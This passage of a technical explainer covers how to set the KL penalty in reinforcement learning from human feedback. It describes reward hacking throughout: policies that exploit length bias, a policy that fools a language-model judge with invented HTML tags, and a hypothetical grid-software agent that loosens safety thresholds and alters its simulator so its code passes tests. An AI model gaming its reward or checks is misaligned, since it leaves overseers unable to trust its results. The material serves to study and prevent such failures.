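The gain in r reaches its maximum of 1 at β = 0.5, where K is 4 nats, and returns to zero at 16 nats. The correlation between r̂ and r under π0 is 0.67. If the error were normal and independent of r, the same correlation would allow a gain of 2 at 4 nats and 4 at 16 nats.

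With d = √K, the gain is d·(1 − d/4), the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N. So a smooth bias can produce the usual pattern of overoptimisation without any rare exploit, although this does not prove that such a bias caused their results. The bias is harmful because extreme length lowers true reward. If length had no effect on r, the error would be independent and true reward would keep rising.

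Real evaluators have biases of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned to write lists and longer summaries. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose revised prompt used the vocabulary that a judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any training of the model's weights, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

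In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve school-level maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer to each problem, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained without regularisation learned to fool it with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it.

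### Heavy-tailed error

When error is heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain a very high proxy reward while staying almost at π0. Kwa and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score at least t, so the mean proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL is at most about

(c/t)·log(1/Pr(r̂ > t)),

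where the probability inside the logarithm is the one under π0. For a heavy-tailed score, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases.

The table shows the effect for a score with Pr(r̂ > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
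| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the score were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require 150 nats. Under the heavy-tailed score, the penalised objective has no maximum for any β, because raising c increases the gain and raising t enough keeps the penalty negligible. The tilted policy does not exist, because the sum Z in its formula is infinite.

A second theorem shows that if the true reward r is light-tailed, its mean can change only slightly when the KL is small. Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost the same true reward as π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

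A real reward model has a highest possible score, so the tilted policy is well defined again, but it may not be useful. Suppose the highest score is 1,000 and π0 reaches it once in a billion draws, as the power law above would predict. The tilted policy then puts most of its probability on that response when β is below about 48. Typical scores differ by only about one unit, so any β above 48 would leave the policy almost unchanged.

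The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that picks at random from the responses scoring above a threshold, the simple method that Sriraman and Block recommend. If the error is independent of r and its tail is sufficiently heavier than r's, the mean true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to its average under π0 as the threshold rises. For example, suppose r is standard normal and the error has the power-law tail above. Selecting the top 2.8% of responses by proxy reward gives a mean true reward of about 1.1, but selecting the top 0.1% gives 0.3 and the top millionth gives 0.03.

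When error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, stricter selection keeps improving true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested that the open reward models they tested were light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and true reward are not independent, as responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. In the length example, the error is light-tailed, but very long answers have both a high error and a low true reward. They also mention that the reward models in Gao's experiments might have had heavier tails, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open models, since theirs could cover only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

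Independence is hard to replace with a weaker assumption. Error that averages zero at every level of quality can still do harm if its size varies, as the earlier example of sound and confused responses showed. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true reward r is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when r lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the selected responses come almost entirely from this middle range. Their mean true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because responses with r near 1 need the smallest error within that range to pass the threshold. Kwa and colleagues instead give the limit as 0.

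Training may not find the policies in the heavy-tailed construction. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL would more likely both keep growing, which could allow true reward to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Suppose a policy gives a hacked response 1% of the time, and that response scores 1,500, contributing 15 to the mean proxy reward. Making the hack more extreme uses more of the KL budget, so the policy has to use less elsewhere. Hacking a tenth less often would reduce the mean by 1.5, while lowering the quality of ordinary responses by a full unit would reduce it by only 1. Optimisation may therefore reduce the quality of ordinary responses first.

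### How much information would a safe reward need?

If a reward model had no serious exploits, there would be little to constrain. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the designer's preferences such a reward would need. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a proxy. Its performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between two baselines:

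- The upper baseline is the value of the best policy that someone could choose without knowing the environment or the preferences.
- The lower baseline is the value, close to zero, of fully optimising a reward that contains no information about the preferences.

Avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy that contains at least D/α bits of information about the true reward. Here D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with success probability V and the other with success probability slightly above the lower baseline. The agent has some chance of bringing about each outcome, averaged over possible environments, and α is the highest of these averages.

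If V is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If α is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment used 300,000. The factor 1/α arises because the reward has to identify many good outcomes, since any one of them may be impossible in the actual environment.

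They give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could correct the reward after discovering either problem, but there are too many possible problems to exclude in advance.

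They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a finite KL penalty for which the regularised policy beats the upper baseline. This requires that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem gives no formula for β, and it shows only that such a proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has.

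The information bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the designer learns nothing about one outcome's value from another's. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, where α becomes the chance of reaching a whole cluster. They argue that α stays very small if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The theorem still fits collections of unrelated exploits better than a bias towards length, which the designer could detect with a modest number of well-chosen labels. Their reference policy also contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences, unlike a pretrained language model.

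### What goes wrong with each rule?

The discrepancy principle and the penalties based on average error both need an estimate of the error's size. Suppose a designer trains several reward models on comparisons from the same annotators and estimates the error from the scatter between their scores. In the length example, all the models would overrate long answers by about the same amount, so the scatter might be 0.1 even though the bias has a standard deviation of 1.06. With s = 0.1, the formula from the average-error section would recommend β = 0, because the spread of the scores, 1.41, is larger than s. But lowering β towards zero would reduce true reward without limit.

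Mistaking the error's standard deviation for the scale s is just as dangerous. The exploit's error has a standard deviation of 0.01, which would equal s if the error were normal. With s = 0.01, the policy at β = 0.5 would have a guaranteed true gain of 9.8, but its actual gain is 0.03. The smallest s that satisfies the tail condition for this error is about 1.9. With that value, even the policy at β = 1 has no guaranteed gain, because its proxy gain is 1.12 and the limit on its gain in error is 2.09.

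The correlation ρ and the angle θ describe π0's responses, so they become outdated as the policy changes. With the exploit, the correlation falls from 0.99995 under π0 to 0.61 at β = 1 and is negative at β = 0.8. With the length bias, it falls from 0.67 to zero at β = 0.5. The theorems that use ρ and θ allow for this change, but only if the designer knows their exact values under π0. A sample of 10,000 responses from π0 has a 99% chance of containing no example of the exploit. In that case, the measured correlation would be exactly 1 and the angle zero, so the χ² formula would give a penalty of zero and the angle rule would not stop training while proxy reward was still rising.

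A policy's distance from π0 does not measure how much error it has picked up. Wahi points out that a policy can move far in a direction where the evaluator stays accurate, or change only slightly but concentrate probability on an exploit near π0.

Rules that enlarge the KL budget as data accumulate can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose a shortage of comparisons adds independent random error with a variance of 2 to the length-biased score. As before, this doesn't change the true gain at a given β, so the best β is still 0.5 and the best true gain is still 1, but the KL at that β rises from 4 nats to 8. As more comparisons remove the random error, the best budget falls back to 4 nats, whereas Aouad and colleagues' rule would increase it. Their rule relies on the proxy being a posterior mean, which has no such bias.

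### Adding the bias to the noise level

In inverse problems, the usual remedy is to treat the known error of the model as part of the noise. *Tensor-Based Reduced-Order Modeling for Optimization-Based Inverse Problems* combines the two as

δ_total = √(δ_noise² + δ_model²)

and applies the discrepancy principle with this total. One test problem was to locate poorly conducting regions inside a material from temperatures measured at its boundary. A fast approximation replaced the full simulator, and the researchers estimated its error by comparing the two. In a test without measurement noise, the unmodified principle would have required an exact fit. Using the approximation's error as δ, they recovered the unknown parameters with average errors of about 1% to 1.5%.

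A reward model's designer has no full simulator to compare the model with, but can use careful ratings of a sample of responses instead if the raters don't share the annotators' bias. The square-root formula also assumes that the two errors are unrelated, but in the worst case the total error is their sum.

This remedy is safe for the length bias but sacrifices true reward. If a designer measures the correlation of 0.67 against careful ratings, that figure already reflects the bias. Among tilted policies, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem then gives the best guarantee at β ≈ 2.2. At that setting the policy moves 0.2 nats and gains 0.4 in true reward, compared with the 1.0 available at β = 0.5. If the designer can tell from the ratings that length is the cause, removing length from the score is better, since true reward then keeps rising as β falls.

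### Measuring the error on the current policy

Optimisation makes exploits more common and therefore easier to find. At β = 1, the exploit makes up 1.3% of the policy's responses, so a sample of 300 has a 98% chance of including it. Reaching the same chance with π0 would take about 4 million responses. The exploit's score of 10 also makes it stand out, since ordinary responses at β = 1 rarely score above 5. A designer could therefore lower β in steps and, at each step, check a random sample of responses along with the highest-scoring ones.

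Very rare exploits remain hard to find this way. In the bottom row of the heavy-tailed table, the policy gives a hacked response once in 100,000 draws. A person reading a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss it, but searching the training logs for extreme scores should find it.

After finding an exploit, developers can label it correctly and retrain the reward model. Suppose this removes the one-in-a-million exploit, but another response, which π0 gives once in a hundred million draws, also scores 10 and has a true reward of 0. The best β then falls from 0.81 to 0.58, and the highest mean true reward among tilted policies rises from 1.1 to 1.6. Retraining thus justifies a weaker penalty but doesn't remove the need for one. Wahi describes this cycle, in which developers repair the evaluator and further optimisation responds to the repair.

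Retraining works best when the reward model is wrong because its data lacked the relevant responses. Annotators who prefer long answers will pass that preference on to the retrained model, but they may object once the policy's answers become absurdly long. Their objections would correct the reward model where the bias does the most harm. Ackermann and colleagues note that collecting new comparisons during training can be expensive, and look for a method that doesn't need them.

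### Changing the divergence or capping the score

The exploit example shows how much the form of the constraint can matter. The table compares several methods that use the same proxy scores.

| Method | Share of the exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best tilted policy (β ≈ 0.81) | 9% | 1.1 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Best-of-100,000 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
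| Best policy with the penalty 0.01·√χ² | 6% | 3.6 |
| Scores capped at 4, β near zero | 3% | 4.1 |

Best-of-N does well because it can't multiply any response's probability by more than N. With N = 1,000, an exploit that has a one-in-a-million probability under π0 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected, however high its score. The designer only needs to know that exploits are rare under π0, not how badly the reward model overrates them.

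The χ² penalty depends more on an accurate estimate of the error. If the designer underestimated the root-mean-square error by a factor of ten and used 0.001·√χ², the best policy would produce the exploit almost every time.

Capping the scores works even better in this example, because few ordinary responses score above 4. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that capping causes errors when the true reward has extreme values. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

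None of these methods corrects the length bias. In that example, r̂ is the sum of q and ℓ, which have the same distribution. Any policy that selects responses by r̂ alone therefore raises the means of q and ℓ equally, whichever divergence limits it.

### Steering towards flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without restricting its distance from π0. Ideally, they would penalise the reward model's loss on comparisons between the current policy's own responses, but that would require new labels, so they penalise the squared size of the policy gradient instead. This gradient measures how quickly the expected proxy reward changes with the network's parameters.

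The argument assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores of two similar responses differ greatly, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most 0.5, but the proxy rewards of one pair differ by 3. Such pairs add at least 0.22 nats, times their share of the comparisons, to the reward model's average loss. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy produces many of these pairs. Penalising the gradient favours flat regions, where a policy produces few of them.

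The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, not language models that choose tokens. The experiments provide more direct evidence. The first three rows of the table give win rates on general instructions, and the others give accuracy on school-level maths problems.

| Test and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
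|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with a language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths with a rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with a rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

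The gradient penalty did best in every row. It also added little computation. In one maths experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The maths results are stronger evidence about systematic error because maths problems have correct answers. For the instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses, so any bias it has would have raised the measured win rate.

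In a related experiment on summaries, judged by a larger reward model, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL term with the current policy. For an ideal optimiser, training through n such periods is equivalent to using π0 throughout with β divided by n. In practice, the resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched that score. During each period, the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses rose and then fell together. The quality of a trained policy therefore depends on the path of optimisation as well as on β, but the theory of tilted policies does not account for the path.

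Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. They did not observe this, but the length bias could cause it, since the score rises gently with length, without a sharp peak. A rare exploit raises a different problem. If we treat each response's log-probability as an adjustable parameter, the exploit's contribution to the gradient is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is its probability. The penalty therefore counteracts the exploit most strongly when q is near one half, and hardly at all once the policy produces the exploit almost every time.

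The gradient penalty also has a strength to set, which the researchers chose by trying several values. They give no formula for calculating it from a known reward error.

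## How is the strength set in practice?

Many developers set β by trying several values, as Ackermann and colleagues did for the strength of their gradient penalty. The developers train one policy per value and keep the one that does best on an evaluation not used in training. This sweep doesn't require an estimate of the reward model's error, because the evaluation measures the result directly. But each value requires a training run, and if the evaluation shares the reward model's bias, developers will choose a β that is too small. The alternatives are to keep β fixed at one value throughout or to have a controller adjust it during training.

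### A controller for β

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target K and let β vary. At each step, the controller calculates the relative error

u = (measured KL − K)/K,

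replaces any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer limit, and sets

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·u).

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and β is 0.1. If the measured KL is 12 nats, u is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. If the next measurement is 9 nats, u is 0.125 and β rises to 0.1033.

β can change by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes 35 steps. This slowness can cause trouble early on. Training starts at a KL of zero, so β falls by 2% per step until the policy approaches the target. After 100 such steps, β would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.013, and it would need about as many steps above the target to recover. The policy could overshoot its budget in the meantime, so the starting value of β still matters. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a version in a widely used software library, asks for a starting value, a target and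 a setting for the speed of adjustment.

The controller finds the β that matches a given budget, but someone still has to choose the budget. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty for reasons besides the reward model's error. In their style tasks, annotators judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic, so they would have needed a positive β even with a perfect model of those judgements.

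### Values in recent training reports

Lambert writes that practitioners have since returned to small fixed values, and that many recent recipes use no KL penalty. The public training code open-instruct uses β = 0.05. Most other published values come from recipes based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

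The values below come from two DeepSeek-AI model reports, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025); *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models; *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms; and *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on tool use. The last row lists recipes that Lambert describes.

| Recipe | Source of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| *Target Policy Optimization*, small models trained from scratch | The task itself | 0.04 |
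| *Target Policy Optimization*, school-level maths | Automatic check | 0.001 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Automatic checks, with reward models added for the last 400 steps | 0.001 |
| *Through the Valley* | Automatic check of the final answer | 0.0001 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Automatic checks and a language-model judge | Varies by domain; weak or zero for maths |
| *DeepTool* | Tool-use tasks | 0 |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3, TMax | Agent tasks | 0 |

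The stated reasons mostly concern speed and stability. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to make the model improve faster. TMax's developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when the reward came only at the end of a task, and errors increased as training went on.

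None of these reasons involves calculating β from a measured reward error. Developers respond to reward error mainly by choosing a different reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an automatic correctness check, which avoided a reward model whose noise could dominate training. DeepSeek-AI also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks in R1, because large-scale training tended to exploit them. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

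R1's developers needed a reward model for general helpfulness. To reduce length bias, they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in its 66,000 training pairs. They found that training longer with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, a limit they chose from experience.

Dropping the penalty makes sense if the automatic checks are accurate, unless the designer values closeness to π0 for its own sake or the optimiser needs the penalty for stability. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments, the KL penalty helped only when a language model was the judge. An automatic check can still have systematic errors, for example if a program passes incomplete tests without working correctly.

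### Why the same β can mean different things

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled each reward model to have mean zero and variance one on π0's responses, so that β stayed comparable when they retrained the reward model. R1's version of GRPO instead rescales rewards separately for each prompt, subtracting the mean reward of the prompt's group of responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation, s. The penalty per nat of KL is therefore β·s in the original units of reward.

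For a right-or-wrong reward, s is 0.5 on a problem the policy solves half the time, and 0.1 on one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The same β is therefore five times weaker on the very hard and very easy problems. With a learned reward model, dividing by s also magnifies small score differences between nearly equal responses, which may be mostly error. DeepSeek-V3.2's version subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by s.

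Response length also matters when comparing KL budgets. A total KL of 8 nats was a third of a nat per token for Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations. It would be about 0.0002 nats per token over a response of 32,768 tokens, the limit in the first part of R1's training. A designer therefore has to check whether each budget is given per token or for the whole response.

Lambert explains that standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss. R1's developers argue that subtracting it from the reward may discourage long answers, because it penalises the KL accumulated over all tokens. For example, if each token adds 0.01 nats and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 5 for a 10,000-token answer.

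The formula that estimates KL can matter even more. Let x be the log of the ratio of a sampled token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3. When the estimator is part of the loss, its derivative is the weight that determines how strongly training changes the token's probability. A positive weight in the table lowers that probability, and a negative one raises it. The correct weight for KL is x.

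| Estimator | Formula | Is its average the KL? | Weight | Weight if the token is 50 times likelier than under the reference | Weight if it is 50 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | x | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | x²/2 | Not in general | x | 3.9 | −3.9 |
| k3 | e⁻ˣ + x − 1 | Yes | 1 − e⁻ˣ | 0.98 | −49 |

k1 works when it is subtracted from the reward, but differentiating it directly in the loss gives every token the same weight, and the effects cancel on average. k3 estimates the KL itself correctly but produces the wrong gradient, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, passes on a recommendation to use k2 instead.

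The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper reports that k3 made training unstable by putting very large weights on tokens that had become rare. The developers multiply k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which restores the correct weight for fresh samples. Uncorrected k3 also restrains exploitation of reward error less than a true KL penalty with the same β, because its weight on a token that has become more likely never exceeds 1, however large the increase.

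Some programs also clip each response's log-ratio to between −τ and τ, so the penalty for one response can't exceed β·τ. With τ = 5, always giving the one-in-a-million exploit from the previous section would incur a penalty of 5β instead of 13.8β. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for τ that balances sampling noise against the distortion from clipping. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence, the rule clips about the most extreme 4% of log-ratios. These belong to the responses whose probabilities have changed most, where a designer would expect to find exploits.

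### Replacing the reference during training

R1's developers replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times in the 10,400-step run that produced R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model. They say a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Each replacement resets the measured KL to zero, although the policy is still as far from π0 as before.

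The policy's total distance from π0 can therefore grow well beyond the budget for any one period. As the previous section noted, t periods of ideal training are equivalent to a single run from π0 with a penalty t times weaker. If proxy rewards are normal and each period moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference, the distance from π0 is 0.5·t² nats, or 50 nats after ten periods. A monitor that measures KL from the latest reference would never show more than 0.5 nats. Staying within 8 nats of π0 over ten periods would limit each period to 0.08 nats.

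Training at β = 1 raises the rare exploit to 1.3% of the policy's responses. If the designer then replaced the reference with the trained policy and trained for a second period at the same β, the exploit would make up 98.5% of responses. A designer who replaces the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original, π0, and continue to measure the policy's distance from it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to replace the reference policy, π0. In its example, π0 gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet a basic policy-gradient method takes exponentially many steps to approach the best reward. Mean reward rises steadily at first, but the best response becomes so rare that training almost stalls. A KL penalty towards π0 doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve also lets the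 best response become rare.

If the reference policy is replaced after each period of training, a strong penalty can keep each period's problem easy while the improvements accumulate. After t ideal periods, the shortfall from the best reward is at most β·log(C)/t, where C is the average number of draws π0 needs to produce a best response. For C = 6 and β = 1, 36 periods bring the policy within 0.05 of the best reward. This result assumes that training uses the true reward. With a learned reward model, by the same theorem, the policy approaches the responses that the model scores highest, including any exploit the penalty was supposed to suppress.

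Replacing the reference can still work better than weakening the penalty when the reward model is imperfect. Besides the fixed values of β, Ackermann and colleagues tried a schedule that kept π0 as the reference and divided β by the number of the current period. This schedule also gave a lower gold reward than replacing the reference. They think replacing the reference works better because the penalty then keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous period. Longer periods also improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL in a 1-billion-parameter model.

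Other recipes control only the distance from the policy that generated the latest training data. The 0.04 penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* works this way. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers ignore responses with below-average rewards if the policy has moved too far since it generated them. Lambert explains that in long tool-using tasks, this short-term drift causes more trouble than drift from the initial model. These controls keep training stable but don't limit the total distance from π0.

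### A procedure that starts from an error estimate

A designer can combine the controller with the formulas from the earlier sections. There appears to be no published test of the whole procedure, although some of its steps are supported by evidence.

1. **Standardise the reward.** Sample responses from π0, subtract each prompt's mean score, and divide all scores by their common standard deviation. This is close to what Ziegler and colleagues did.
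2. **Estimate ρ.** Ask careful raters to score two of π0's responses to each of several hundred prompts. The correlation between the differences in rating and the differences in r̂ estimates ρ, which should then be lowered by two standard errors. Random mistakes in the ratings also lower the estimate, which makes the procedure more cautious.
3. **Convert ρ into a starting budget.** Use the largest KL at which Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still rules out a loss of true reward. For tilted policies and normal proxy rewards, this is 0.3 nats at ρ = 0.5, 0.6 at 0.71, 0.9 at 0.8 and 1.4 at 0.9. The theorem is proven, but using it to choose a budget is an inference, and real scores may not be normal.
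4. **Train to the budget.** Use the controller and always measure KL from the original π0. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments support this step.
5. **Rate the new policy's responses.** Use the same prompts and measure the gain in true reward. If the relation between score and rating hasn't changed and is a straight line, this gain should be ρ times the proxy gain, with both in standard deviations. A smaller gain suggests that high-scoring responses are worse than the first sample implied. This comparison follows from the earlier theory, but the recipes above don't report using it.
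6. **Decide what to do next.** If the gains agree, double the budget. If true reward is rising much more slowly than predicted, retrain the reward model with the new ratings. If it has fallen, return to the previous checkpoint and tighten the budget. These thresholds are a matter of judgement.

The evidence for retraining is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, using labels on the current policy's responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on π0's responses. In the style tasks, the extra labels made no clear difference. Tang and colleagues' bound also supports using labels from a distribution closer to the current policy, but it doesn't determine how many labels to collect.

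The choice of raters matters as much as their number. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation task, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four responses, but they agreed with the hired annotators only 46% of the time. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected this exploited simple rules the annotators used to judge quality. New ratings from the same annotators would probably not have revealed the problem.

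This example of the procedure uses invented numbers. The designer has raters score two responses to each of 400 prompts and finds ρ = 0.75, with a standard error of 0.02. Two standard errors below this is 0.71, so the starting budget is 0.6 nats. At each check, raters score two of the new policy's responses to each prompt, so the measured gain has a standard error of about 0.05. All gains are in standard deviations under π0.

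| KL from π0 (nats) | Proxy gain | Predicted true gain | Measured true gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Double the budget |
| 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.10 | Double the budget |
| 2.4 | 2.19 | 1.64 | 1.35 | Retrain the reward model |

At 2.4 nats, the measured gain is 0.29 below the prediction, a gap of about four standard errors after allowing for the uncertainty in ρ. True reward has still risen since the previous check, but by 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.48. The designer reads the responses with high scores and low ratings and finds that many end with a needless summary. Among the current policy's responses, the correlation between score and rating has fallen to 0.45.

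After retraining, the correlation on fresh ratings of that policy's responses is 0.65, or 0.59 after subtracting two standard errors. The same conversion allows a further step of 0.4 nats from the current policy. Under the normal model, if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, the square roots of the distances add. The policy would then be about 4.8 nats from π0, rather than the 2.8 nats obtained by adding the distances directly. The designer should therefore set the controller's target using the KL from π0 and rate the responses again when training reaches that target.
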